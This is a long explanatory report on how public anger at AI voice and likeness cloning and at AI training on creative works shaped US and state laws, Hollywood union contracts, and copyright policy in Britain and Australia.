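On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT. Many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson had declined OpenAI's request to voice the assistant. On the day of the demonstration OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". Johansson's lawyers contacted OpenAI and the company withdrew the voice, as The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) recounts.

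OpenAI withdrew Sky within a week of the demonstration as a direct effect of the backlash, though it is hard to say whether the public or the lawyers worried the company more. OpenAI said it had hired a different actor, who used a natural speaking voice, and had never meant to imitate Johansson. If so, Sky was not a digital replica of Johansson, and the dispute was closer to Midler's, in which a company hired a human soundalike.

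Four months later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on digital replicas. Neither would have helped Johansson. One, AB 2602, covers contract clauses that let a company use a replica in place of work the performer would have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. The law sets no other penalty.

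The other law, AB 1836, covers dead celebrities. California already let heirs sue over the use of a dead celebrity's appearance in advertisements and on merchandise, with minimum damages of $750, but it exempted films and music. AB 1836 also lets heirs sue over an unauthorised replica in a film, programme or recording, with minimum damages of $10,000.

Legislators introduced both bills in early 2024, before the Sky dispute, and SAG-AFTRA sponsored them. The contract bill closely follows terms that the union won from Hollywood studios at the end of its 2023 strike. The second bill fits the George Carlin case better than the Sky dispute. A podcast released an AI imitation of the dead comedian in January 2024, and his estate sued. The Sky dispute has therefore not been shown to have affected the content of California's laws. Its publicity may have helped the bills in their last months, although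 union-sponsored bills to protect actors don't usually need much help in California.

### Sora 2

OpenAI released its video model Sora 2, and a phone app for sharing the videos, on 30 September 2025. Users could scan their own faces and let other people put them in videos, according to iAfrica. OpenAI called these scans "cameos" until the company Cameo won a legal challenge over the name. Living people were supposed to appear only if they had opted in by scanning their faces.

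OpenAI's opt-in rule did not cover dead historical figures, and within days users were sharing clips, many of them crude, of Martin Luther King, Michael Jackson and Robin Williams. The rule also failed to protect some living people, including the actor Bryan Cranston, who appeared in clips without having opted in. Film studios found their characters all over the app because OpenAI at first allowed them unless the owner objected.

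Objections came quickly, and OpenAI soon made concessions. On 3 October Altman promised the owners of characters more control, closer to the opt-in rule for faces. Three days later the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, demanded immediate action, and Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending AI videos of him. Large talent agencies complained on behalf of their clients. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King, and that representatives of other recently dead public figures could ask for the same. On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

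These policy changes are unusually clear, direct effects of the outrage. OpenAI made them within three weeks and announced two of them jointly with the people who had complained. But families of the dead still had to ask, and OpenAI changed its rules when it faced an estate, a union or a studio with lawyers. In February 2026, ByteDance also promised better safeguards after studios and actors objected to the clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt.

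The Sora app passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 it had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Web and app access ended on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies use the model. OpenAI also dropped a deal with Disney to bring licensed Disney characters to Sora. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) puts the deal at $1 billion.

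AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) mentioned the alarm in Hollywood, but OpenAI gave a different reason for closing the app. A spokesperson told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would focus on research for robots. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power and that OpenAI was putting business products first. Sora was an obvious thing to cut because generating video takes a lot of computing power and people were losing interest in the app.

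The outcry has not been shown to have contributed to the closure. The new restrictions might have driven users away by making the app duller, but downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November, after OpenAI had tightened its rules. That month's Android release will have raised the figure, though. The outcry also did not put OpenAI off AI video for good, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported later in the year that the company planned to bring the model back.

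### The NO FAKES bill

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act would give everyone in the United States a likeness right against digital replicas. The May 2026 text is the fourth version, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The first draft appeared in October 2023, six months after "Heart on My Sleeve", and Blackburn's announcement still names the song as its high-profile example. The announcement also describes a Baltimore school employee who faked a recording of the principal making racist remarks, to show that the bill doesn't only protect pop stars. The song counts as a contributing cause of the bill, but Sky and Sora 2 can't have prompted it because both came later. Johansson did call for legislation after the Sky dispute, and OpenAI restated its support for the bill in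 the joint statement with Cranston.

The U.S. Senate's amended *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) borrows from Tennessee's law, including the record companies' right to sue, but is much more detailed.

| | ELVIS Act | California's AB 1836 | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Everyone, and heirs for at least 10 years | Heirs of people whose identity had commercial value, for 70 years | Everyone, and heirs for 10 to 70 years |
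| What is forbidden | Publishing an unauthorised voice or likeness; distributing tools made mainly for that | Making or distributing an unauthorised replica in a film, programme or recording | Publishing an unauthorised replica; distributing tools made mainly to copy identified people |
| Who is liable | Publishers and toolmakers who act knowingly | Makers and distributors | Publishers and toolmakers who act knowingly; platforms that ignore a notice |
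| Main exceptions | News, criticism, satire, parody | The same, and documentaries | The same, and libraries and universities |
| Money | Damages and profits | $10,000, or damages if higher | From $5,000 a work for an individual to $750,000 for a platform, or damages and profits if higher |

The right would cover only "highly realistic" replicas that people can readily identify as a particular person. Living people could license their replicas for up to ten years at a time but could never sell the right. After death, the heirs would hold it for ten years and could renew it every five years, up to a total of seventy, as long as they kept using the dead person's voice or image in public. Having a recording on sale counts as use, so the estate of any singer with a back catalogue could probably keep renewing. Labelling a clip as AI-made would be no defence, which makes sense because the complaint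 is about consent.

The bill's supporters included the record companies, Disney, SAG-AFTRA, YouTube, TikTok and, surprisingly, OpenAI. The section on tools helps to explain OpenAI's support. A toolmaker would be liable only if it designed or marketed its product mainly to copy specific people without permission, or if the product had little other commercial use. The maker of a general video generator would therefore not be liable, even if some users made replicas with it. An app like Sora, where people also share their videos, would have to remove replicas when someone complained, which OpenAI had more or less agreed to do already.

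### The free-speech objections

The bill exempts parody and satire, so its critics mostly worry about how it would work in practice. Somebody who finds an unauthorised replica online would notify the platform, which would have to remove it as soon as it could. Sites built on users' uploads, the largest group, would also have to remove identical copies uploaded later. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply would risk up to $750,000 for each work. Because deleting a lawful parody would carry no comparable risk, a cautious platform that received a notice about one would delete it.

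The 2026 version of the bill lets the person who posted a clip object to its removal. Holland & Knight (2026) say the platform then restores the clip if nobody sues within 14 days, but the bill refers to a platform that "opts to replace" the clip, so a platform could also leave it down. The person objecting would have to sign before a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, while the person complaining could sign electronically. A teenager who has made a joke video of a politician probably wouldn't go to a notary to object. Both parties would owe at least $25,000 for a knowingly false statement.

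A platform that leaves up a disputed clip would owe only actual damages if it reasonably believed the clip was not a digital replica. But the clause does not mention a reasonable belief that a replica was parody, which is harder to judge than whether a clip is a replica.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, made much the same complaint about over-removal in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It also objected that the bill would not create the single national standard its sponsors had promised. The bill would override many state laws on replicas in films, songs and similar works, but would leave in place any that existed on 2 January 2025, including California's two laws, which took effect the day before.

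The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, although four of its members voiced concerns, mostly about free speech. On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a formal vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relying on Politico, reports that Cruz asked whether the bill might apply to AI images like those President Trump posts, or to satire from sites like *The Onion*. Cruz had supported the bill in committee, according to the same report, though the committee took a voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted.

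In a *New York Times* essay on 21 November, Bryan Lourd, who heads the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fourth time.

### Denmark and Britain

In June 2025 Denmark's culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, announced a bill, with wide support in parliament, that would use copyright law for a similar purpose. People could demand the removal of realistic imitations of their appearance or voice, and performers could object to imitations of their performances. Both protections would last until fifty years after death, and parody and satire would stay legal. People who posted imitations would face claims for compensation rather than new fines, and the government planned to use existing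 European Union rules to punish platforms that did nothing. It planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. Engel-Schmidt presented the bill as an answer to deepfakes in general, not to one Danish scandal. This suggests that a country can want such a law without a domestic case like "Heart on My Sleeve", though foreign scandals may have influenced the bill.

British law gives people no general right over their likeness. Celebrities can sometimes sue a company that falsely implies they endorse its goods, and data protection law gives everyone some control over their image. In *Beyond Copyright*, written for the Musicians' Union, the law lecturer Hayleigh Bosher considers why copyright may not fill the gap. The performers' union Equity wants a new "personality right" over a person's voice, likeness, movements and mannerisms. Its *Protect Performers* petition on Megaphone UK claims there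 are "no protections in place", which overstates the case.

The petition received its first signatures on 19 November 2026 and passed 5,000 six days later. By the end of the month, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and other stars had signed it as an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. The petition is open to supporters as well as Equity members, though The A.V. Club describes all 5,000 signatories as members.

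The letter's famous signatories are new to the campaign, but Equity has been making the same demand since it launched Stop AI Stealing the Show in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The government also asked about digital replicas in its December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI. If Britain does legislate, the letter will be at most a contributing cause. Equity published it while its film and television members were voting on a new agreement with producers that includes terms on digital scanning, so the letter may have been partly aimed at the producers.

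### Why did these cases move lawmakers?

Cloned voices and faces have produced more law than most other uses of AI that angered people, plausibly because three conditions were in place. The victims were named and widely recognised, legislators could extend an existing right by adding "voice" or "digital replica" to the law, and an organised industry could supply a draft and keep lobbying for it. Tennessee met all three conditions and passed its law within a year of the song. Britain has the victims and the union but lacks the existing right. The right was also missing in the Studio Ghibli episode, since copyright does not protect a drawing style.

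But the NO FAKES bill has still not become law, even though the victims of cloning include some of the most famous performers in the world and the bill's sponsors could build on decades of state law. The record companies, the studios and several of the biggest technology companies support it. Blackburn's announcement quotes the RIAA, the record companies' trade body, as saying that the White House recommended it too. Senator Chris Coons, its lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

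The national bill faces industry opposition that was largely absent in Tennessee. The internet industry played little part in the debate there, but a federal law would bind every large platform, and some of them would rather not police parody. The bill also faces procedural obstacles, because one senator can block the fast route to passage and the slow route takes Senate floor time that leaders save for other business. It then became part of a larger dispute when Blackburn wanted it in a package that would also override some state AI laws and protect children online. Raw Story reports that Cruz told Trump the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

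The existing right may have slowed the bill down. A singer in Nashville or an actor in Los Angeles already has most of what the bill offers, so its strongest supporters can wait. Each state law also adds to the dispute over which state laws Congress should override.

Cruz's success with the Take It Down Act suggests that an organised entertainment lobby isn't essential either. The act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Fake pictures of Taylor Swift had drawn wide attention to the problem in January 2024, but when Cruz introduced the bill that June, he told the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Besides having an identifiable victim, the bill could build on many states'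 existing laws against sharing real intimate pictures. It was also easier to defend on free-speech grounds, since more senators will defend a fake video of a politician than fake nudes of schoolgirls.

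## Did public hostility help writers and actors win limits on AI?

One senator blocked the NO FAKES bill in September 2026. By then, Hollywood's writers and actors had been limiting the use of AI for three years through contracts with the studios. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, told a labour conference in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. The dates support his claim, although as a union negotiator he had an interest in making it.

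### How a contract can do the work of a law

American labour law requires an employer to bargain in good faith with the union that represents its employees. Neither side has to agree, but any agreement they reach becomes a contract covering everyone in that kind of job. If the employer breaks it, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whose rulings the courts normally enforce.

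In Hollywood, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains for the big studios and streaming services together, so one agreement binds all of them. Many smaller producers sign too, because the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, forbids its members to work for a producer that hasn't. These agreements can restrict practices that are otherwise legal, such as paying a writer less because a chatbot wrote the first draft. But they bind only the companies that sign them, and they expire after three or four years.

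### The writers' terms

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 over streaming pay, staffing and AI. Writers earn more for an original screenplay than for a rewrite, and their later payments depend on their credit. The guild worried that a studio could have a chatbot draft a poor script and then hire a writer at the lower rate to fix it.

According to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*, "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". This rule defines what counts as literary material. A studio may still generate a script with AI, but the result doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material. Whoever turns it into a usable screenplay is therefore paid and credited as its first writer, as the guild's *Know Your Rights* page explains. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and can't make them use AI. Writers may choose to use AI if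 the studio consents.

The guild and the studios did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts, though the guild reserved the right to argue that they couldn't. In the 2026 contract, the studios agreed to notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and to discuss the licence on request, according to WGA West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. The guild did not win a right to refuse such licences or a guaranteed share of the money.

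### The actors' terms

SAG-AFTRA's film and television members struck for 118 days, from July to November 2023. The AI terms in their contract deal mainly with digital replicas. For example, a studio might hire an actor for three days and later want a replica to perform scenes that would have taken two more. The studio would have to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, get the actor's consent and pay for the two days, unless the actor's existing fee would have covered them. It generally needs new consent to use the replica in a different film.

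The union added to these terms in 2026. The table's sources are SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| | 2023 contract | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | To make a replica, and for uses beyond the scene as scripted and performed | To dub an actor into another language with a replica, for productions that start shooting from July 2027 |
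| Pay | The actor's daily rate for the days the replica saves | A minimum day rate, and payments for reuse, for replicas that the producer did not create |
| Notice | 48 hours before a scan | Notice to the union of paid licences to train commercial AI on performances |
| Synthetic performers | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain | A promise not to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" |
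| Damages over synthetic performers | Money only | Money, possibly more than a human actor would have earned |
| Strikes | No specific term | No replica of an actor who could refuse the work |

In the 2023 contract, the main definition of a replica required the actor's physical participation, usually a scan. Better tools now let studios build replicas from footage they have already shot, and the 2026 contract also gives those replicas the same protection.

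Video game performers needed a longer strike, of 320 days, to win their own agreement in July 2025. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. Without that right, a game company could keep using a striking actor's replica to produce new lines. The film actors won a similar protection a year later. The games agreement also sets minimum rates for replicas. It exempts ordinary editing, such as noise reduction and pitch changes, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025).

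### Tilly Norwood

The AI actress Tilly Norwood first appeared in a comedy sketch in July 2025. The Dutch comedian and producer Eline Van der Velden developed the character at the production company Particle6. At an industry event in Zurich on 27 September, she said that talent agencies were interested and that one would sign the character "in the coming months". TheWrap's *WME Won't Sign AI Actress Tilly Norwood, Leaders Say* (2025) reports that she hoped it would become the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman.

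At that point Norwood had appeared only in short social media clips, and it was unclear whether the character could play a scene with anyone else (NPR, carried by Michigan Public, 2025). Actors were still alarmed. Emily Blunt, on reading about Norwood during a podcast, said "we're screwed" and begged agencies not to sign it. Mara Wilson, who starred in *Matilda* as a child, asked why nobody had hired one of the young women whose faces were used to make the character. *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle 'AI actor' Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025) reports that others thought it significant that the first AI actor to attract agents was a young woman whom her makers could fully control.

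SAG-AFTRA also warned in its 30 September statement that producers who had signed its contract could not use a synthetic performer without notifying the union and bargaining over it. They had accepted this duty in 2023.

Within days, two agencies publicly refused to represent Norwood. Richard Weitz, co-chairman of the large agency WME, said "We represent humans" and that nobody had approached WME about the character. The president of Gersh, another agency, called it frightening and also ruled out representing it. The refusals were direct effects of the outcry, but the agencies gave up nothing by refusing, and executives at both expected the question to come up again. Van der Velden replied on Instagram that Norwood was "a piece of art" and not a replacement for a person, and turned off comments on the post.

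The outcry did not end the project. In July 2026, CBS News reported in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* that the character would lead a film called *Misaligned*. Van der Velden said that in the film "art will be imitating life".

The 2026 contract would make it hard for a major studio to cast Norwood as an ordinary human character, but it doesn't bind producers who haven't signed it. A studio that has signed might still be able to justify the casting if the character were an AI, an example Crabtree-Ireland has given. The contract does even less about the union's complaint that developers trained the software on actors' performances without permission. Studios must give notice when they sell a licence to an outside AI company, but developers who copy films without a licence have no contract with the union.

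### What happened to the "Tilly tax"

In January 2026 SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland suggested making synthetic performers as expensive as human ones, and predicted that producers would then "choose a human every time", according to The A.V. Club. The union had already negotiated a version of this for advertisements, where a producer who casts a synthetic performer must pay 1.5 times an actor's session fee plus benefit contributions. For films, the union was expected to propose that studios pay into a compensation fund the amount a union actor would have earned. This would resemble the fund that American musicians won from record companies after their strike in the 1940s.

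The fee would probably not have worked as well as Crabtree-Ireland predicted. A studio that replaces an actor also saves on travel, insurance, reshoots and waiting for the actor to be free, so it might save money even after paying the full amount into a fund.

The studios refused the payment. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who called it a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. Studios dislike writing rules for technology nobody has used yet, because a bad rule would bind them for years. The argument has some merit, since the union itself said in April 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica*, that it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers. The entertainment lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman also saw an advantage in settling cases as they arise, when both sides will know what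 the AI is for.

So the studios accepted the "significant additional value" test instead. A producer has to show that a synthetic performer adds something that neither a human actor nor a digital replica of one could, and the union can go to arbitration if it disagrees. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is a long time to hold a film crew. He also argues that the uncertainty is "itself a deterrent", because the contract doesn't define the phrase. That is plausible while nobody knows how arbitrators will rule, but if the first few rulings favour the studios, the uncertainty and most of the deterrent will disappear.

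### Members who wanted more

Some actors thought the 2023 terms were far too weak. Justine Bateman, who had advised the union on AI, objected that the contract allowed human-looking synthetic performers instead of banning them. Matthew Modine, a member of the union's national board, opposed ratification, partly over AI. Critics also doubted that consent meant much for an actor with little bargaining power, since a producer could hire someone else who would sign. The 2026 contract addresses this concern only slightly. Producers now need an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but they don't automatically have to tell the actor what it is.

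In 2023, 78% of voting SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract, on a turnout of 38%. In 2026, 91.42% approved, on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The larger majority may mean that the new terms satisfied members, but about four in five of those eligible didn't vote, so the result is weak evidence of what critics thought.

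### Do the studios comply?

Outsiders can't tell how well the studios comply. The unions meet regularly with them about their AI use, but the actors' meetings are confidential, and so may be any talks about training licences. The writers' guild still asks members to report studios that tell them to use AI or give them AI-generated material, which suggests it relies on writers to notice violations.

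The best-known dispute arose in video games. In May 2025, *Fortnite* players could talk to a Darth Vader that spoke in an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed to the use of his voice, but SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal labour board against the game's production company, saying that it had replaced union work without notice or bargaining, a complaint that the family's consent did not address.

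### Sympathy or strikes?

In a Gallup poll in August 2023, 72% of Americans sympathised more with the striking television and film writers than with the studios, while 19% favoured the studios. For the striking actors, the figures were 67% and 24%. But in the same poll, 75% sided with car workers against their employers, in a dispute mainly about pay. So the sympathy probably had more to do with how Americans felt about unions and large companies that summer than with AI.

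The timing suggests that the strikes won the limits. When the writers walked out in May 2023, the studios had rejected their guild's AI proposals and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to the guild's published summary of both sides' positions. By late September, the studios had accepted most of what the guild wanted. In between, the actors joined the strike and shut down most of the remaining production, and Warner Bros. Discovery told investors that the strikes would cut its earnings that year by $300 million to $500 million. The studios also saved money while they weren't filming, but they were running out of new shows.

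The negotiators gave the same explanation. After the actors' strike, SAG-AFTRA's leaders told members in a message that their solidarity had helped win "the necessary leverage". Union leaders naturally flatter their members, but the studios' change of position fits the claim.

Public hostility to AI helped the union make its case. In July 2023 Crabtree-Ireland said that studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use their likenesses for ever. The AMPTP denied it, but the accusation spread much more widely than anything about streaming payments and made AI one of the things people remember about the strike. By this report's tests, public feeling was a contributing effect at most in 2023, because the unions had made their demands before the outcry.

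There was no strike in 2026, and *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) describes the talks as free of drama. The studios wanted a four-year contract, a year longer than usual, for stability. The union agreed only after they "made it worthwhile to members", according to *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (SAG-AFTRA, 2026). The studios also knew from 2023 what a strike would cost them. The outcry over Norwood plausibly made synthetic performers a higher priority in these talks, and it gave the proposed tax its name. But the union had won its first contract terms on synthetic performers two years before Norwood appeared, so here too the outcry was only a contributing cause.

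Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026) reports that members of the British union Equity also voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scanning in December 2025, though the ballot was indicative and didn't commit anyone to refuse. SAG-AFTRA, the American union, has used its influence outside contracts too, most successfully as the main supporter of New York's law requiring advertisements to label AI-generated performers, according to Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*.

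### Illustrators and translators

Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune in September 2023 that he hoped the writers' deal would be a model for other creative industries. Freelancers have found that model hard to follow. Screenwriters can bargain together because studios hire them as employees. Most illustrators and literary translators are independent businesses, and American competition law may treat them as a cartel if they agree on minimum prices. Each can refuse work individually, but a publisher can usually find somebody else.

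Britain's Society of Authors surveyed about 800 of its members in January 2024. Among them, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% of illustrators and 43% of translators said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

Illustrators have public sympathy, which is sometimes enough to win concessions from companies. After players spotted AI in a *Magic: The Gathering* picture in January 2024, the publisher first denied it, then admitted it and promised to change how it worked with outside suppliers. It already had a rule against AI in the game's finished art, and its customers care who paints the cards. Marvel, however, kept the AI-made credits of *Secret Invasion* despite illustrators' complaints. Translators rarely get as much attention,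 because few readers notice who translated a book and hardly anybody notices who translated a manual.

The comparison exaggerates what a union can do, because the technology threatened these trades at different times. Companies had used machine translation for years before ChatGPT, whereas the studios were still calling synthetic actors hypothetical in 2026. The Hollywood contracts also haven't stopped work from disappearing for other reasons. In WGA West's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026), the guild's president, Michele Mulroney, spoke of "industry contraction." The AI terms protect a writer's fee and credit on a show, but they don't require a studio to make it.

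## Did artists' protests change copyright policy?

The Hollywood contracts bind studios, but most companies that build AI models have no contract with the people whose films, songs and books they copy. Copyright law determines whether they need permission. Britain and Australia have considered changing that law in the developers' favour, and musicians, writers and publishers in both countries have campaigned against the changes.

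### Why training involves copying

To train a model, a developer downloads and stores text, pictures or music, often billions of items. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how programs then remove duplicates, break the text into fragments and compress the pictures, which creates more copies. The finished model mostly holds statistical patterns rather than the works, though it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared many times in its training data. Copyright gives owners control over copying, so a developer needs their permission unless the law makes an exception. Britain has exceptions for temporary copies and for data mining in non-commercial research, but neither gives much protection to a company that trains models for sale.

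A text-and-data-mining exception lets developers copy protected works to train AI without permission. If the exception has an opt-out, developers can use any work whose owner has not refused. The European Union adopted such a rule in 2019. For online works, owners must refuse in a machine-readable form, such as an instruction to web crawlers in a site's robots.txt file. This is easy enough for a newspaper that runs its own website, but much harder for a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's sites. Opting out also does not remove a picture from a model that a company has already trained.

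### Britain's first attempt, and its second

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, the British government announced a copyright exception that would have let anyone with lawful access to a work data-mine it for any purpose, with no opt-out for rights holders. Music companies and publishers objected, a House of Lords committee criticised the plan, and a minister dropped it in February 2023, all with little attention from outside the industries concerned.

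A new Labour government tried a milder version. Its consultation, which opened on 17 December 2024, set out four options: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception with an opt-out and require developers to be more open about what they copied. The government said it preferred the last option.

The campaign against the opt-out peaked on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. National and regional newspapers ran the same front page, with the slogan "Make It Fair". More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios. Its twelve track titles formed a sentence telling the government not to legalise music theft for the benefit of AI companies. In May Elton John told the BBC that ministers were "absolute losers", and he, Paul McCartney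 and Dua Lipa were among more than 400 well-known people who signed a letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer.

The fight in Parliament was over a data bill that did not mention AI training until Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments. She wanted developers to disclose which works they had used, because owners can't enforce their rights if they don't know that anyone has infringed them, but she did not try to ban the exception. The Lords first backed her on 28 January 2025, by 145 votes to 126. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the amendments. On 12 May, two days after the musicians' letter, the Lords voted for a new version by 272 to 125, and for further versions three more times in the following weeks.

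The January vote came four weeks before the newspaper front pages, so the campaign did not start the revolt in the Lords. The campaign may well have enlarged the revolt, since nearly twice as many peers voted against the government in May as in January. But later votes on a contested bill often draw more peers, and the parties had time to organise between the two votes.

The Lords gave way in June 2025, as they usually do when the elected house insists. In return, the government promised to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law that month without the duty to disclose training data that campaigners in the Lords had sought. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) attributes the standoff to the creative industries' anger at the government's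 stated preference.

### What did the British government give up?

On 18 March 2026 the UK government said that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but it did not rule it out. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that the government "no longer has a preferred option", and the law firm Osborne Clarke concluded that all the options remained open.

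Ministers put off any copyright reform until they were confident it would work, and said they would not intervene in the licensing market for now. They proposed to work with the industry on best practice for openness about training data, which might lead to a law. They also planned work on labels and a consultation on digital replicas.

The report did propose one change to the law. Since 1988 Britain has given copyright protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. The UK government proposed to abolish this protection, arguing that copyright exists to reward human creativity. Works that people make with AI's help would still be protected. Most people who answered that question in the consultation wanted the same. This is a rare case of copyright policy reflecting an objection to a work's origin, although the rule is little used.

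The government said it retreated because of the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in AI and in other countries' laws. The consultation received 11,520 responses, of which only 3% backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly. That figure is a poor measure of public opinion because most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters that campaigners had circulated.

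The opt-out also had little support among AI developers and researchers, some of whom complained that it was stricter than the rules in competing countries and so would not attract AI training to Britain. The government would have found it easier to override musicians if the companies it hoped to please had supported the plan.

Little has happened since March. In August, Edward Phelan's petition for a legal duty to disclose training data, *Protect creators' rights*, passed 10,000 signatures, which obliged the government to respond. It replied on the petition's page that ministers were still considering what part openness should play and would not change copyright law unless they were confident that the changes were workable. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask which department was now in charge of the subject after a government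 reorganisation. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin.

As of December 2026, British copyright law on AI training is the same as before the consultation. The campaigners prevented a change they feared but have not yet obtained any of the changes they wanted.

IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) credits McCartney and Elton John in its headline. By the tests set out at the start, the outcry contributed to the retreat. Organised industries already wanted that retreat, and they had won a similar one in 2023 without help from famous singers. The celebrities probably made the second retreat quicker and more public, and may also have made it harder for ministers to return to the opt-out quietly.

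### Australia ruled it out, then reconsidered

In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, raised the idea of a copyright exception for text and data mining (Complete Music Update, *Australian government blocks potential AI copyright exception*, 2025). The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out that October. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she said the government supported the creative industries and wanted to give them certainty. She left open a paid scheme in which collecting societies, which license music and text on behalf of many owners, would grant licences for AI.

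Australia's decision was firmer than Britain's and came sooner, with much less celebrity protest. Musicians had spoken against the idea at a Senate hearing, but Australia had no silent album and no repeated parliamentary defeats. Industry lobbying and a sympathetic government seem to have been enough, though the British dispute may have helped by showing Australian ministers what to expect.

For a while the government's language grew even stronger. In July 2026 a delegation led by APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, took an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures to Parliament, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026). Two weeks later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in his speech *AI in Australia's interests* that no company should train AI on Australian work unless the artist controlled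 its use and its price, and he called anything less "theft".

On 15 September an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled confidential documents from the government's consultation. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two proposals in them. Under one, a developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not protected. Under the other, developers would sign deals with collecting societies, which could license the work of everyone in the industry, including people who had never joined. Under both, artists who objected would have to protect their work digitally.

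The opposition's Michaelia Cash called this a "text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". That fairly describes the first proposal. The second fits that description less well, because developers would pay for what they used. But an artist who did nothing would still lose control of the price, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's speech. Ministers could reply that an opt-out is itself a form of control.

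Pocock also alleged that the cabinet was considering giving AI companies a copyright carve-out in exchange for at least $50 billion of investment in data centres and about $350 million a year for a creative fund. The government rejected this account, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*.

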